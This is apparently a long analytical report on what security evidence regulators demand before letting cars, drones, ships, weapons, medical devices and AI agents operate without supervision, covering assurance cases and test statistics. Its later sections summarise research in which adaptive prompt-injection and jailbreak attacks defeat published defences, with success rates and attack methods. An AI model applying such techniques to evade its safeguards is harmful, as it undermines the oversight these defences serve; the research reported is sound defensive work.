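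Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) allows six months for objections from 30 July 2026, so the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and only if no more than a fifth of the participating countries object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a shorter estimate of about a month. A document to guide interpretation of the regulation may follow in March 2027.

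Both texts require the manufacturer to present a safety case, an argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system, monitor its vehicles in use and report serious events. Manufacturers must provide some of this evidence even for less independent systems. Driver assistance falls outside both texts, but Regulation 171, which covers driver-control assistance systems, already requires manufacturers to demonstrate a safety management system every three years and report each year on how the systems operate, according to a German paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs.

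Security has a much smaller place in the draft UN Global Technical Regulation (GTR). Inside Global Tech reports that vehicles must incorporate cybersecurity and software update capabilities. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, adds that the recorder for automated-driving data needs protection against unauthorised access and manipulation. That would help investigators, who lacked such protection in the OpenAI case. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the GTR as treating cybersecurity as a duty throughout the vehicle's life, consistent with Regulation 155. But *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarises the draft's main parts under six headings, none of which concerns security.

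Both texts distinguish cars that need a person ready to take over from cars that don't. AUTOCRYPT describes extra duties for the cars that need this person, such as checking that the person is ready. Neither AUTOCRYPT nor the two law firms mention a stricter security test for the other cars.

Relying on Regulation 155 works in countries that apply it, but a country that adopts only the GTR could require a detailed safety argument without a matching security approval. For example, under the guidance proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers' reports of cyber incidents would have to match the procedures of Regulation 155 only "where this Regulation is applied". Manufacturers would report any cybersecurity threat identified to a safety-relevant control unit, whereas an earlier draft required a report only once the unit had been compromised.

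### The control room and the missing manufacturer

Driverless fleets also create a security problem that ordinary cars don't. Companies that run them usually have staff who monitor the vehicles remotely and send them guidance or commands to stop. Someone who breaks into the company's office computers might be able to send those instructions too.

Regulation 155 makes manufacturers manage the risks that come from their suppliers. A fleet operator is a customer, so the regulation doesn't define how anyone should manage the risks it creates. Britain raised this gap in an April 2026 paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. It proposed that manufacturers identify those risks and tell operators the minimum security they expect of any workstation that connects to the vehicles. If adopted, this would be a security requirement that follows from independence, since a car that only its driver controls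 has no such workstation.

The regulators also haven't agreed on terms for the different kinds of remote help. A British paper from October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, separates disabling a vehicle's automation, watching a fleet, giving a vehicle information and driving it remotely. It suggests agreeing on definitions first, without adding requirements. The differences matter for security because an attacker who can only watch a fleet can invade people's privacy, while one who can drive the vehicles can kill someone. The working group expects to finish its final draft amendments by January 2029, so a binding rule on the subject could be several years away.

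Another British paper found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching instructions on how to assess them, and some instructions have no matching requirement. These gaps would leave some duties to the judgement of each approval authority.

In May 2026, Germany asked what happens when a manufacturer shuts down and can no longer carry out its duties. Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer should watch for attacks until the last vehicle of a type is off the road, but a bankrupt company can't. When the electric carmaker Fisker went bankrupt in 2024, the future of software support for its cars became uncertain. A person can still drive a car with outdated software, at some risk, but a city could reasonably make continued security support a condition of a driverless taxi's operating permit.

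### California, Washington and Beijing

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards that still require no evidence of cybersecurity. NHTSA publishes voluntary guidance instead. Its 2017 guidance on automated driving listed vehicle cybersecurity as one of twelve safety elements. In July 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on topics for a new edition. Cybersecurity is not among the fifteen potential chapters listed by GlobalAutoRegs, although NHTSA could cover it in another chapter, such as the one on driverless deployment.

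U.S. states decide who may operate driverless cars. Under the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2018, a company needs one permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third, called a deployment permit, to offer its vehicles to the public. To test without a driver, the company has to monitor a communication link between the car and a remote operator. Only the deployment permit requires the company to certify that its vehicles meet suitable industry standards for defending against, detecting and responding to cyber-attacks.

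California applies its security condition to autonomous vehicles in public use, whether or not they need a driver. Mercedes-Benz, whose Level 3 system requires a driver ready to take over, and Waymo, whose taxis have nobody at the wheel, both needed a deployment permit and had to make the same security certification. Companies certify themselves, and the rules specify no particular standard or independent test. The Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public. It did so with Cruise's driverless cars in October 2023, though not because of a cyber-attack. The department proposed a broad revision of its rules in April 2025.

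China has separate mandatory standards for security and automated driving. Its cybersecurity standard, GB 44495, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. It covers both ordinary and automated cars, and prescribes technical tests of the vehicle as well as an audit of the manufacturer. The automated driving standard, GB 44721, covers Levels 3 and 4. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the government published it on 30 July 2026 and that it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

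### Drones flown beyond sight

A drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight needs special permission in both the United States and Europe. In the US, the operator needs a Federal Aviation Administration waiver under Part 107, the rules for small drones, which contain no cybersecurity requirement. In August 2025 the agency proposed a general rule for such flights, Part 108, that would require operators to have policies and processes to protect their networks, devices and data from unauthorised access. Manufacturers would declare that their aircraft met accepted standards.

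The proposed Part 108 is written for highly automated aircraft, which flight coordinators would mostly supervise. Operators would need either a permit or a fuller certificate, depending mainly on the size and number of their aircraft and the type of work. The proposal does not require more security evidence for more independent aircraft. But the move from Part 107 to Part 108 would still link security to independence, because operators would take on a cybersecurity duty when they went from flying within sight to flying beyond it.

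The European rules make a similar link. They divide drone flights by risk into open, specific and certified categories. The open category, which needs no prior authorisation, excludes flights beyond the pilot's sight except in limited cases with an observer or a follow-me function. It also excludes autonomous operation, defined as flight in which the pilot cannot intervene. Both normally fall into the specific category, where the operator needs measures against unlawful interference and unauthorised access. For most flights in this category, the national aviation authority reviews a risk assessment before it gives permission, and can later suspend or revoke it.

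Some hand-flown drones must also meet a security requirement. Class C2 drones, which weigh less than 4 kilograms, need a control link protected against unauthorised access, even if the pilot always keeps them in sight. This protection wouldn't have stopped Todd Humphreys's 2012 attack, which used false GPS signals and didn't involve the control link.

### Autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has written a code for ships that operate partly or wholly without a crew. The IMO scheduled a voluntary version for May 2026 and a mandatory one for January 2032 at the earliest. Until the code becomes mandatory, the country where a ship is registered decides whether it may sail without a crew.

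Shipping companies already have security duties for crewed vessels. Since 2021, the IMO has expected them to address cyber risk in their safety management systems. Flag states audit these systems or appoint inspection bodies, called classification societies, to do so. Classification societies also require most large ships ordered since July 2024, with or without a crew, to have cyber defences, including ways to detect an attack and recover from it.

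An uncrewed ship differs from a crewed one mainly in its dependence on a link to shore. If an attacker blocks or takes over that link, no captain is aboard to switch to manual steering. Drafts of the code therefore cover connectivity and remote operation separately. In practice, the link is one more thing to protect, but the code doesn't set security levels that rise with each degree of autonomy.

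### Weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, covers weapons that select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. It requires both to have cybersecurity and protection against tampering in proportion to the possible consequences of an unintended attack or of losing control to an unauthorised party. It also requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt.

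Who checks this evidence depends on how independently the weapon operates. Senior Pentagon officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before use in the field. They have to verify, among other things, that the design minimises failures that could lead to loss of control. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review. Neither do some autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, such as ship and base defences that usually target incoming missiles or other weapons.

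The directive also requires a new review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, mission or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Civilian regulators have no close equivalent to the rule on countermeasures. Regulation 155, for example, requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current, but a new kind of attack doesn't by itself reopen the approval of their cars.

The Pentagon both wants the weapons and judges whether they are ready, which weakens the protection. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

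### Networked medical devices

Since March 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required cybersecurity evidence for most new medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The manufacturer must submit a plan for handling flaws found after sale, show that its processes give reasonable assurance of security, and list the device's software components. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse an application that lacks this material, and in its guidance it also asks for penetration test results.

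The law makes no distinction based on independence, so the same section covers an insulin pump that adjusts the dose by itself and a connected pump that waits for the patient to confirm each dose. But the FDA expects the evidence to reflect the possible harm, so the manufacturer of the self-adjusting pump should need to provide more. As with cars, the higher requirement comes from the risk assessment, not from a separate rule for autonomous devices.

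The duty continues after approval. Failing to maintain the required security processes or provide patches is a prohibited act, so the FDA can take enforcement action against a manufacturer that neglects the security of an old product.

### Delivery robots and AI agents

Pavement robots and software agents rarely need a separate security licence, but general product laws are starting to apply to them. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires that a machine's safety controls withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. This requirement covers machines in general, and the regulation's special provisions for autonomous mobile machines are mainly about supervising them. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected products sold in the EU, including software, and most of its obligations are due to apply from December 2027.

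The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use or output. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its purpose. An AI that scores CVs for a recruiter would qualify because the Act lists assessing job applicants as a high-risk use, while an agent that pays invoices generally would not. Independence also matters, because a system with a listed use can be exempt if it only prepares or improves work that a person does, unless it profiles people. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until December 2027.

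Neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor the AI Act provides for a permit to run an agent unsupervised. A company can connect an agent to its bank account without a regulator's approval, unless the rules for its industry require it.

### Auditing the company or testing the machine

Many of these permissions depend at least partly on an audit of how a company works. At a UN meeting in March 2026, Japan's representative said that the new driving rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

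There is a good argument for taking this approach to security. A test shows how one version of a product stood up to the attacks its testers tried. A week later someone may discover a new attack, or the manufacturer may send out an update. An audit can check whether the company would notice and respond. It should expose problems like Unitree's failure to answer researchers' emails, which a test of the robot would miss. Audits can also cover suppliers and servers, which testers working on a single vehicle may never see.

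The main objection is that a company with excellent procedures can still sell an insecure product. Auditors may confirm that it assesses risks, trains its engineers and records its decisions without discovering that every robot has the same key. Written procedures are also easier to produce than a machine that resists attack, so a manufacturer under pressure may concentrate on the documents. But testing can also miss parts of a system, such as the server behind DJI's certified Romo vacuum.

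Regulation 155 requires both, which seems right, but its tests depend heavily on the manufacturer's judgement. The authority tests a sample of the defences and concentrates on the risks the manufacturer rated high. Suppose a manufacturer lists 200 risks and rates 20 high, and the authority tests 15 of those and 5 of the other 180, chosen at random. A serious weakness that the manufacturer wrongly rated low then has a 1 in 36 chance of being tested. The authority would find a weakness missing from the list only by luck or by looking beyond the manufacturer's documents.

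Authorities may also differ in strictness. Each sets the minimum performance it will accept and shares its methods with the others, who can object. A manufacturer can currently get its management certificate from one authority and its vehicle approval from another. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026), France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Britain proposed in May 2026 that both should come from the same authority, so that it would have all the relevant information. A British paper had warned a month earlier of huge consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities, because a management system covers the whole company.

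American law makes it harder to adopt audits as a federal requirement. Sidley points out that federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, which suits a crash test better than a judgement about a company's processes. The AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who run motor vehicle departments, still wants the United States to adopt the safety case, with independent reviewers and repeated audits. Its six pages of comments on the draft GTR don't mention cybersecurity.

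### The permissions compared

| Permission sought | Security evidence demanded | Who checks it | What happens if it lapses | Does it rise with independence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a vehicle type (UN Regulation 155) | Management certificate, risk assessment, test results | Approval authority, by audit, document check and sample tests | Authority reconsiders the approval and may withdraw it | No fixed step, but defences must match the risk |
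| Sell a car with automated lane keeping (UN Regulation 157) | Compliance with Regulation 155 | Approval authority | Authority may withdraw the approval | No |
| Sell an automated vehicle (UN Regulation 185, not yet in force) | Cybersecurity and update capabilities, protected data recorder | Approval authority, with audits and a safety case | Authority may withdraw the approval | More safety evidence from Level 3, little extra on security |
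| Deploy autonomous cars in California (2018 rules) | Company's own statement that it meets industry standards | Department of Motor Vehicles receives the statement | Department may suspend or revoke the permit | Same at Levels 3 and 4 |
| Fly a drone beyond sight in the US | None in Part 107; cybersecurity policies under the proposed Part 108 | Federal Aviation Administration | Agency may withdraw permission | Yes, between the two sets of rules |
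| Fly a drone beyond sight in the EU | Measures against interference and unauthorised access | National aviation authority for most flights | Authority may suspend or revoke permission | Partly, because autonomous flight needs a stricter category |
| Sail a ship without a crew | Cyber risk management, and built-in defences on new ships | Flag state and classification society | Ship may lose its certificates and face detention in port | Mostly the same, plus protection of the link to shore |
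| Field a US autonomous weapon | Cybersecurity, anti-tamper measures and realistic tests | Test officials, then senior Pentagon officials | Substantial changes require a new review | Yes, in who reviews the evidence |
| Sell a connected medical device in the US | Plan for flaws, secure processes, list of software components | FDA | FDA may take enforcement action | No, but evidence should match the possible harm |

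## How does an assurance case connect security evidence to a permission?

An assurance case states the desired permission as a claim about the system, then shows step by step how the evidence supports that claim. An authority deciding whether to let a machine act alone may receive a risk assessment, an audit and a penetration test report. The assurance case supplies the reasoning these documents lack about whether together they justify the permission.

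### The parts of a case

BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018), a British code of practice better known as PAS 11281, defines the parts of an assurance case. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the robot obeys only its operator". Evidence can come from tests, design documents or experience in use. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. An assumption is a claim made without justification. Engineers usually draw the case as a tree, with the top claim above its subclaims and the evidence at the bottom.

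The argument is easy to neglect because the evidence can seem sufficient without it. Suppose a robot refused all 500 forged commands that testers sent it. Concluding that it obeys only its operator also requires showing that the testers tried every route by which commands arrive, and that the robots on the street run the same software as the one tested. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, call these extra conditions side claims. They want each step of reasoning to be deductive, meaning that if the subclaims and side claims are true, the claim above them must be true as well. Where a step falls short of this, the assurance case should mark the gap.

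A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists three types:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a video of a stranger steering the robot.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. Perhaps the testers' radio was faulty and half the forged commands never reached the robot.
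- An undercutting defeater is a gap between the evidence and the claim, as when the testers tried the mobile network but forgot Bluetooth.

### Security-informed safety

Safety engineers often rely on assumptions that hold for accidents but fail under attack. Suppose a robot's camera and radar each miss an approaching car once in 1,000 crossings. If they fail independently, both will miss the same car about once in a million crossings. But an attacker who alters the software that reads both sensors can make them miss the same car whenever he likes, so the failures are no longer independent and the one-in-a-million estimate no longer holds. BSI gives the same warning about backup components and layers of protection in general.

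In security-informed safety, an approach that Bloomfield and colleagues set out in 2013, analysts check a safety case for assumptions of this kind and ask whether an attacker could make each one false. If so, they need evidence that the attacker would be stopped, or the safety claim that depends on that assumption fails. Bloomfield later co-wrote PAS 11281, which sums up the idea as "if it's not secure, it's not safe". It recommends that companies include security evidence in all their safety cases and examine their assumptions about the number, abilities and motives of attackers.

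Nobody can show that a machine would resist every attacker, so PAS 11281 suggests naming the strongest attacker the design should withstand. It uses a five-level scale from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A level 4 attacker, such as an organised criminal group, can spend several person-weeks on a target and use every publicly available tool. A level 5 attacker, such as a hostile state, can spend years and develop its own tools. A company might claim that its robot resists attackers up to level 4 and prepare a recovery plan for level 5. The company would have to revisit the claim if someone released a tool that let weaker attackers do what previously only a state could.

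PAS 11281 covers only security problems that could affect safety, so the slogan is narrower than it sounds. The flaw that exposed the cameras of 7,000 DJI vacuum cleaners would mostly fall outside its scope. Security measures can also be dangerous. A door that stays locked when its electronics fail keeps out thieves but may trap people in a fire.

The British Standards Institution (BSI) released a revised edition of *Connected automotive ecosystems* in April 2026. Broadly, security staff identify threats, weaknesses and possible remedies, while safety staff judge the consequences and manage the risk. BSI expects each group to inform the other, since a security specialist may discover a new hazard and a safety engineer may notice a new weakness.

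### What UL 4600 and ISO/SAE 21434 require

UL 4600 is an American standard for safety cases about vehicles that drive without human supervision, and it leaves most security issues to other standards. According to the scope statement of its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), a company needs a security plan and must consider some points specific to autonomous vehicles. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse and physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor.

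UL 4600 sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk, according to UL Standards & Engagement. A system is "safe" if its risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this gives latitude to whoever writes the case. An independent assessor must check the case but may work for the same company, and the company doesn't have to publish it, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard. If a city learns that a driverless taxi conforms to UL 4600, it therefore knows that a structured argument exists and that someone has checked it. The city would have to read the argument to find out what claims it includes about attackers.

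ISO/SAE 21434, the road vehicle standard behind the threat analysis described earlier, explicitly requires a security argument (Mohamad, 2021, *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems*), which it calls a cybersecurity case. The manufacturer assembles the case from documents produced in the standard's other steps and needs it before releasing the product for production. Stroud, another author of PAS 11281, explains in a talk that ISO/SAE 21434 offers a general framework for managing risk but no guidance on specific controls, and that PAS 11281 adds this guidance.

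A maker of driverless cars could use its ISO/SAE 21434 cybersecurity case to support the claims about attackers in its UL 4600 safety case. Neither standard ties the amount of security evidence to a level of automation, so the maker has to work out how much evidence it needs based on the permission it wants.

### A delivery robot asks to cross roads alone

The following case is invented for illustration and is far shorter than a real one, which can run to thousands of pages. A delivery robot already travels alone on pavements, and its operator wants permission for it to cross roads unsupervised. The top claim is:

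**At 40 listed crossings, in daylight, the robot can cross safely without supervision, even if an attacker of up to level 4 tries to interfere.**

The claim specifies the place, the conditions, the degree of independence and the opponent. One branch of the case shows that the robot crosses safely when nobody interferes, and the example takes this branch as established. The security branch has five subclaims.

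| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Commands: the robot moves only on its operator's orders | Every robot has its own key. Outside testers spent six weeks sending forged commands, including some from another robot's account, and the robot obeyed none |
| Updates: the robot runs only software that the operator has approved | The robot refused all 60 altered or outdated updates in a test. Auditors checked how the company guards the key that it uses to sign updates |
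| Sensing: false signals can't lure the robot into traffic | In trials with imitation satellite signals, dazzled cameras and vehicles disguised from the radar, the robot waited at the kerb whenever its sensors disagreed |
| Fleet access: someone who takes over one robot or one employee's account can't control other robots | Testers with full control of one robot and a dispatcher's password failed to take over another in two weeks |
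| Safe stop: the operator can always halt the robot, and a robot that loses contact while crossing clears the road before stopping | The robot cleared the road in all 300 tests that cut its link mid-crossing. Engineers confirmed that a separate chip can cut power to the motors and that the main computer can't reprogram it |

A side claim connects the five subclaims to the top claim by stating that they cover every way an attacker could make a crossing dangerous. Its evidence is an STPA-Sec analysis checked against an attack tree. The case also assumes that nobody tampers with the traffic lights, which belong to the city. An authority that doubts this assumption could ask the city for evidence, or remove the crossings with traffic lights from the list.

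Suppose the operator never ran the trials with disguised vehicles. Nothing suggests that the robot is easy to fool in this way, but the sensing claim has lost part of its support, so the top claim no longer follows. The remaining evidence may still justify a smaller permission. For example, the robot could cross after an employee has seen through a fixed street camera that the road is clear and approved the crossing. A disguise that fools the robot's radar shouldn't fool a person watching from a different place. If only 12 of the 40 crossings have street cameras, the robot may use those 12, with approval each time. The operator would also have to show that the camera picture is genuine and up to date.

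Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar trade-off between the strength of a claim and confidence in it. Safety integrity levels, which run from 1 to 4, measure how reliable a safety function has to be. Someone who is 90% confident that a system meets level 3 might, with some further assumptions, be 99% confident that it does better than level 2.

Next, suppose the operator has all the evidence in the table and has received the full permission. A researcher then finds that anyone within Bluetooth range can install altered software, because the program that checks updates mishandles very long file names. All 60 updates in the test had short names. The table shows the effect.

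| Subclaim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | False | The researcher has installed unapproved software |
| Commands | Unsupported | Altered software could skip the check on who sent a command |
| Sensing | Unsupported | Altered software could ignore a disagreement between the sensors |
| Fleet access | Unsupported | A hijacked robot could infect others over Bluetooth, a route that the testers didn't know about |
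| Safe stop | Partly stands | The separate chip can still cut the motors, but the main computer has to clear the road first |

The top claim and the narrower permission for 12 crossings both fail, because altered software could let a robot cross without the employee's approval. The missing trial affected only one subclaim, but the software flaw damaged all five because the other four relied on the robot running the right software. The operator can still halt the robots and should try to do so while they are on pavements, where a stopped robot does less harm than in the road. The permission to travel alone on pavements should also be reviewed, because it probably relied on the same software.

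*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats the case for a top claim as incomplete until every potential defeater has been dismissed or accepted as a residual doubt. The paper also recommends a quick way to investigate weaknesses found after release, starting with the most significant. For the robot, the most significant is the update flaw, since fixing it could restore the other subclaims too. The operator would correct the checker, repeat the test with long file names and make sure no robot was already running altered software. BSI advises companies to keep enough staff to revise their cases, so that the paperwork doesn't hold up a security fix.

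### How companies use security cases

Researchers have written more about how to construct security cases than about how well they work. *Security Assurance Cases* (2020) reviewed 51 papers and found 26 methods, only four of which focused on evidence. Sixteen covered a complete case, but five of those gave no example of the evidence. Thirty-six papers tried out their proposals, usually on an illustrative example. Outsiders checked the proposals in only five of these, and experts built the case in only two.

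Car makers have practical reasons to be interested in assurance cases. In *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles* (2020), Mohamad, Åström and colleagues studied the needs of two large Swedish vehicle makers. Mohamad reports 13 possible uses for a case across a vehicle's life, and 13 regulations, standards and guides in the EU, the United States and China that either called for a case or would be easier to satisfy with one. His goal was to help companies decide whether a product is secure enough to release.

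Companies often aren't organised well enough to support such a decision. Mohamad, Steghöfer and colleagues (2024), in *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations*, interviewed staff at six companies in the car and medical industries. The companies failed to recognise some of their own documents as security evidence, and didn't manage the evidence across the organisation. Many other companies the researchers approached said the subject was on their agenda but nobody was working on it, so the six that took part were probably ahead of most.

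Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, mostly about how they decide whether to believe one. The most common methods were review by colleagues or others, looking for defeaters, and using checklists. The interviewees disliked methods that calculate a confidence score, and complained of extra work and poor guidance.

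They have some reason to distrust the scores. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study in which Graydon and Holloway showed that all 12 methods they examined for calculating confidence can give implausible results. A simpler calculation, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider sound but often too pessimistic, adds up the doubts. If the operator of the delivery robot has 5% doubt about each of the five subclaims and about the side claim, the total doubt could be as high as 30%. An authority could then count on only 70% confidence that the security argument holds, even though each part looks strong.

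Some leading AI developers now refer to safety cases when deciding which safeguards a more capable model needs. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* calls this adoption limited and inconsistent, and notes disagreement over whether safety cases suit general-purpose AI. Even leading companies often lack a system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. Without one, a developer that learned of a successful prompt injection couldn't easily do what the robot's operator did and trace which of its claims had failed.

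None of these studies compares the security of products with and without an assurance case, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from its logic and its long use in safety engineering.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

The people who write an assurance case usually work for the company that wants the permission, and their task is to argue for granting it. This invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever supports what one already believes. *CoDefeater* (2024) gives the example of the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, although the model had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that those preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that the case had become a paperwork exercise.

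Independent review helps because an outsider has less reason to want a favourable answer. But Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod project's independent adviser had approved the work without checking it properly. Bloomfield and Rushby add that outside reviewers usually see a case only occasionally, mostly towards the end, when changes are expensive. A reviewer needs time, access to the evidence and the freedom to refuse approval. An assessor who works for the applicant may lack that freedom.

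Another remedy is to write down the defeaters, so that anyone can see which objections the authors considered. This can also become a formality. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic method, the search for defeaters suffers from the same bias it is meant to correct. Authors can also fill the list with weak objections that are easy to answer. Diemert and colleagues describe one measure that simply counts resolved defeaters. A robot maker that has resolved 19 out of 20 would score well on it, even if the unresolved defeater is that strangers can install software on the robot.

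*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reasons for including or dismissing each defeater, along with its severity and the assumptions involved. The card for the robot might have read: "Could the robot accept an altered update? We dismissed this because it refused all 60 altered updates. We assume that these resemble what an attacker would send." A reviewer who read that assumption might have asked about file names.

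Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, also requires evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. They recommend measures such as this one:

**weight of evidence = (T − F) ÷ (T + F)**

T is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and F is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a robot has made 10,000 crossings without an attack. If few people have tried to attack it, that record is almost as likely for an insecure robot as for a secure one. With T at 95% and F at 94%, the weight is about 0.005. Now suppose that skilled testers have failed to break in, which would happen 90% of the time with a secure robot and 30% with an insecure one. The weight is then about 0.5, roughly a hundred times greater. These percentages are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements such as "low" or "high" to numbers. To estimate F even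 roughly, the people writing an assurance case have to consider how likely their evidence would be if their claim were false.

They also suggest having a different team write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. That team needs only one strong defeater. Any doubts that remain are recorded, and someone has to accept them deliberately. All this adds work, which Diemert's interviewees already saw as an obstacle. As of 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby had used the ideas in training and research projects and still hoped to see them applied to major systems.

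An authority could state which claims in an assurance case each permission depends on, and withdraw the permission if one of them fails. This would make the case harder to treat as paperwork, because the operator would have a commercial reason to keep the evidence up to date. But the operator would also have a reason not to disclose a flaw that could take its robots off the road, so the authority would need to hear from outside researchers as well.

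## How much evidence is enough when someone is trying to break the system?

A company that wants its robots or AI agents to work alone often offers a clean test record as evidence. Statisticians can calculate how much this record proves about accidents, but it proves much less about attacks, because an attacker chooses what the system will face next.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a delivery robot passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. It may still fail occasionally, and the trials may have missed this by luck. If its chance of failing each trial is p, its chance of passing all n trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

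**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

The statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.3% after 1,000 trials with no failures. A fleet that has 10,000 encounters with pedestrians and cyclists every day could therefore still fail in as many as 30 of them. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30,000 trials with no failures. One failure in the original 1,000 would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

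In the simple model of expected loss, the unsupervised robot with broad authority can be allowed at most a 0.22% chance of compromise in a year. If each robot-year were an independent trial, the rule of three would require about 1,350 of them without a compromise to show this, which a fleet of 1,350 robots could complete in twelve months. But robots that run the same software are not independent. If one flaw would expose them all, a year without a compromise may only mean that nobody found it. At worst, the fleet's year counts as one trial instead of 1,350, and a single clean trial rules out only failure rates above 95%.

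### Why an attacker breaks the formula

The rule of three also assumes that future encounters will resemble the trials, but an attacker can repeat whatever works, such as a sticker that fools a robot's camera. If random testing shows that an AI agent obeys 0.3% of hostile emails, an attacker who has found one of those emails can resend it and succeed every time.

Persistence helps even an attacker who learns nothing from his failures. If each attempt has a chance p of working, k independent attempts succeed at least once with probability:

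**1 − (1 − p)^k**

By the rule of three, 1,000 clean trials show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3% per attempt. At 0.3%, an attacker has a 45% chance of success in 200 attempts and a 95% chance in 1,000. So 1,000 clean trials can't rule out that an attacker would probably break the system within 1,000 tries. To keep that attacker's chance of success below 5%, the testers would need about 58,000 clean trials, and even that would be too few if the attacker learns from earlier attempts.

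It may be better to count attackers than attempts. If ten skilled teams each spend six weeks on the robot and none breaks in, the exact version of the formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the chance that a comparable team would succeed, even though the company has paid for more than a year of expert work. The bound is too optimistic if the teams share the same training and overlook the same things.

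### Adaptive attacks on AI agents

Many developers have tested their defences against prompt injection on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the attacker can respond to the defence. They took 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model do something its developer forbids. For each, they chose the attack method they thought most likely to work. In the automated methods, a program proposes a text, measures how well it did, and revises it. They also held an online competition with more than 500 human attackers.

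Most of the defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The table shows the results for defences against prompt injection attacks in which the attacker tried to make the model misuse its tools or to get past a filter.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
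| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again with a harmless request, and treats repeated actions as a sign of injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

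The contrast with fixed, known attacks was largest for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and MetaSecAlign. These attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. A buyer who saw only those figures would have thought the defences were nearly perfect.

On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. The human attackers had only limited information about the systems. A vendor that tests its agent only with automated tools may therefore overestimate the agent's resistance to attack.

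The study is a limited guide to real risk. Nasr and colleagues gave the automated attacks plenty of computing power and sometimes a detector's confidence scores, which a real attacker might not see. They wanted to learn whether each defence could fail, not what resources an attacker would need. The rates also come from different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove it is the best of the group. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

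Other experiments had similar results. Earlier in 2025, Qiusi Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight defences for AI agents, with a success rate above 50% against each. Andy Zou and colleagues ran a public competition in which people made 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts against 22 agents. Only about 3% of the attempts worked, but nearly all the agents broke most of the rules being tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

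### Reading the scores in a system card

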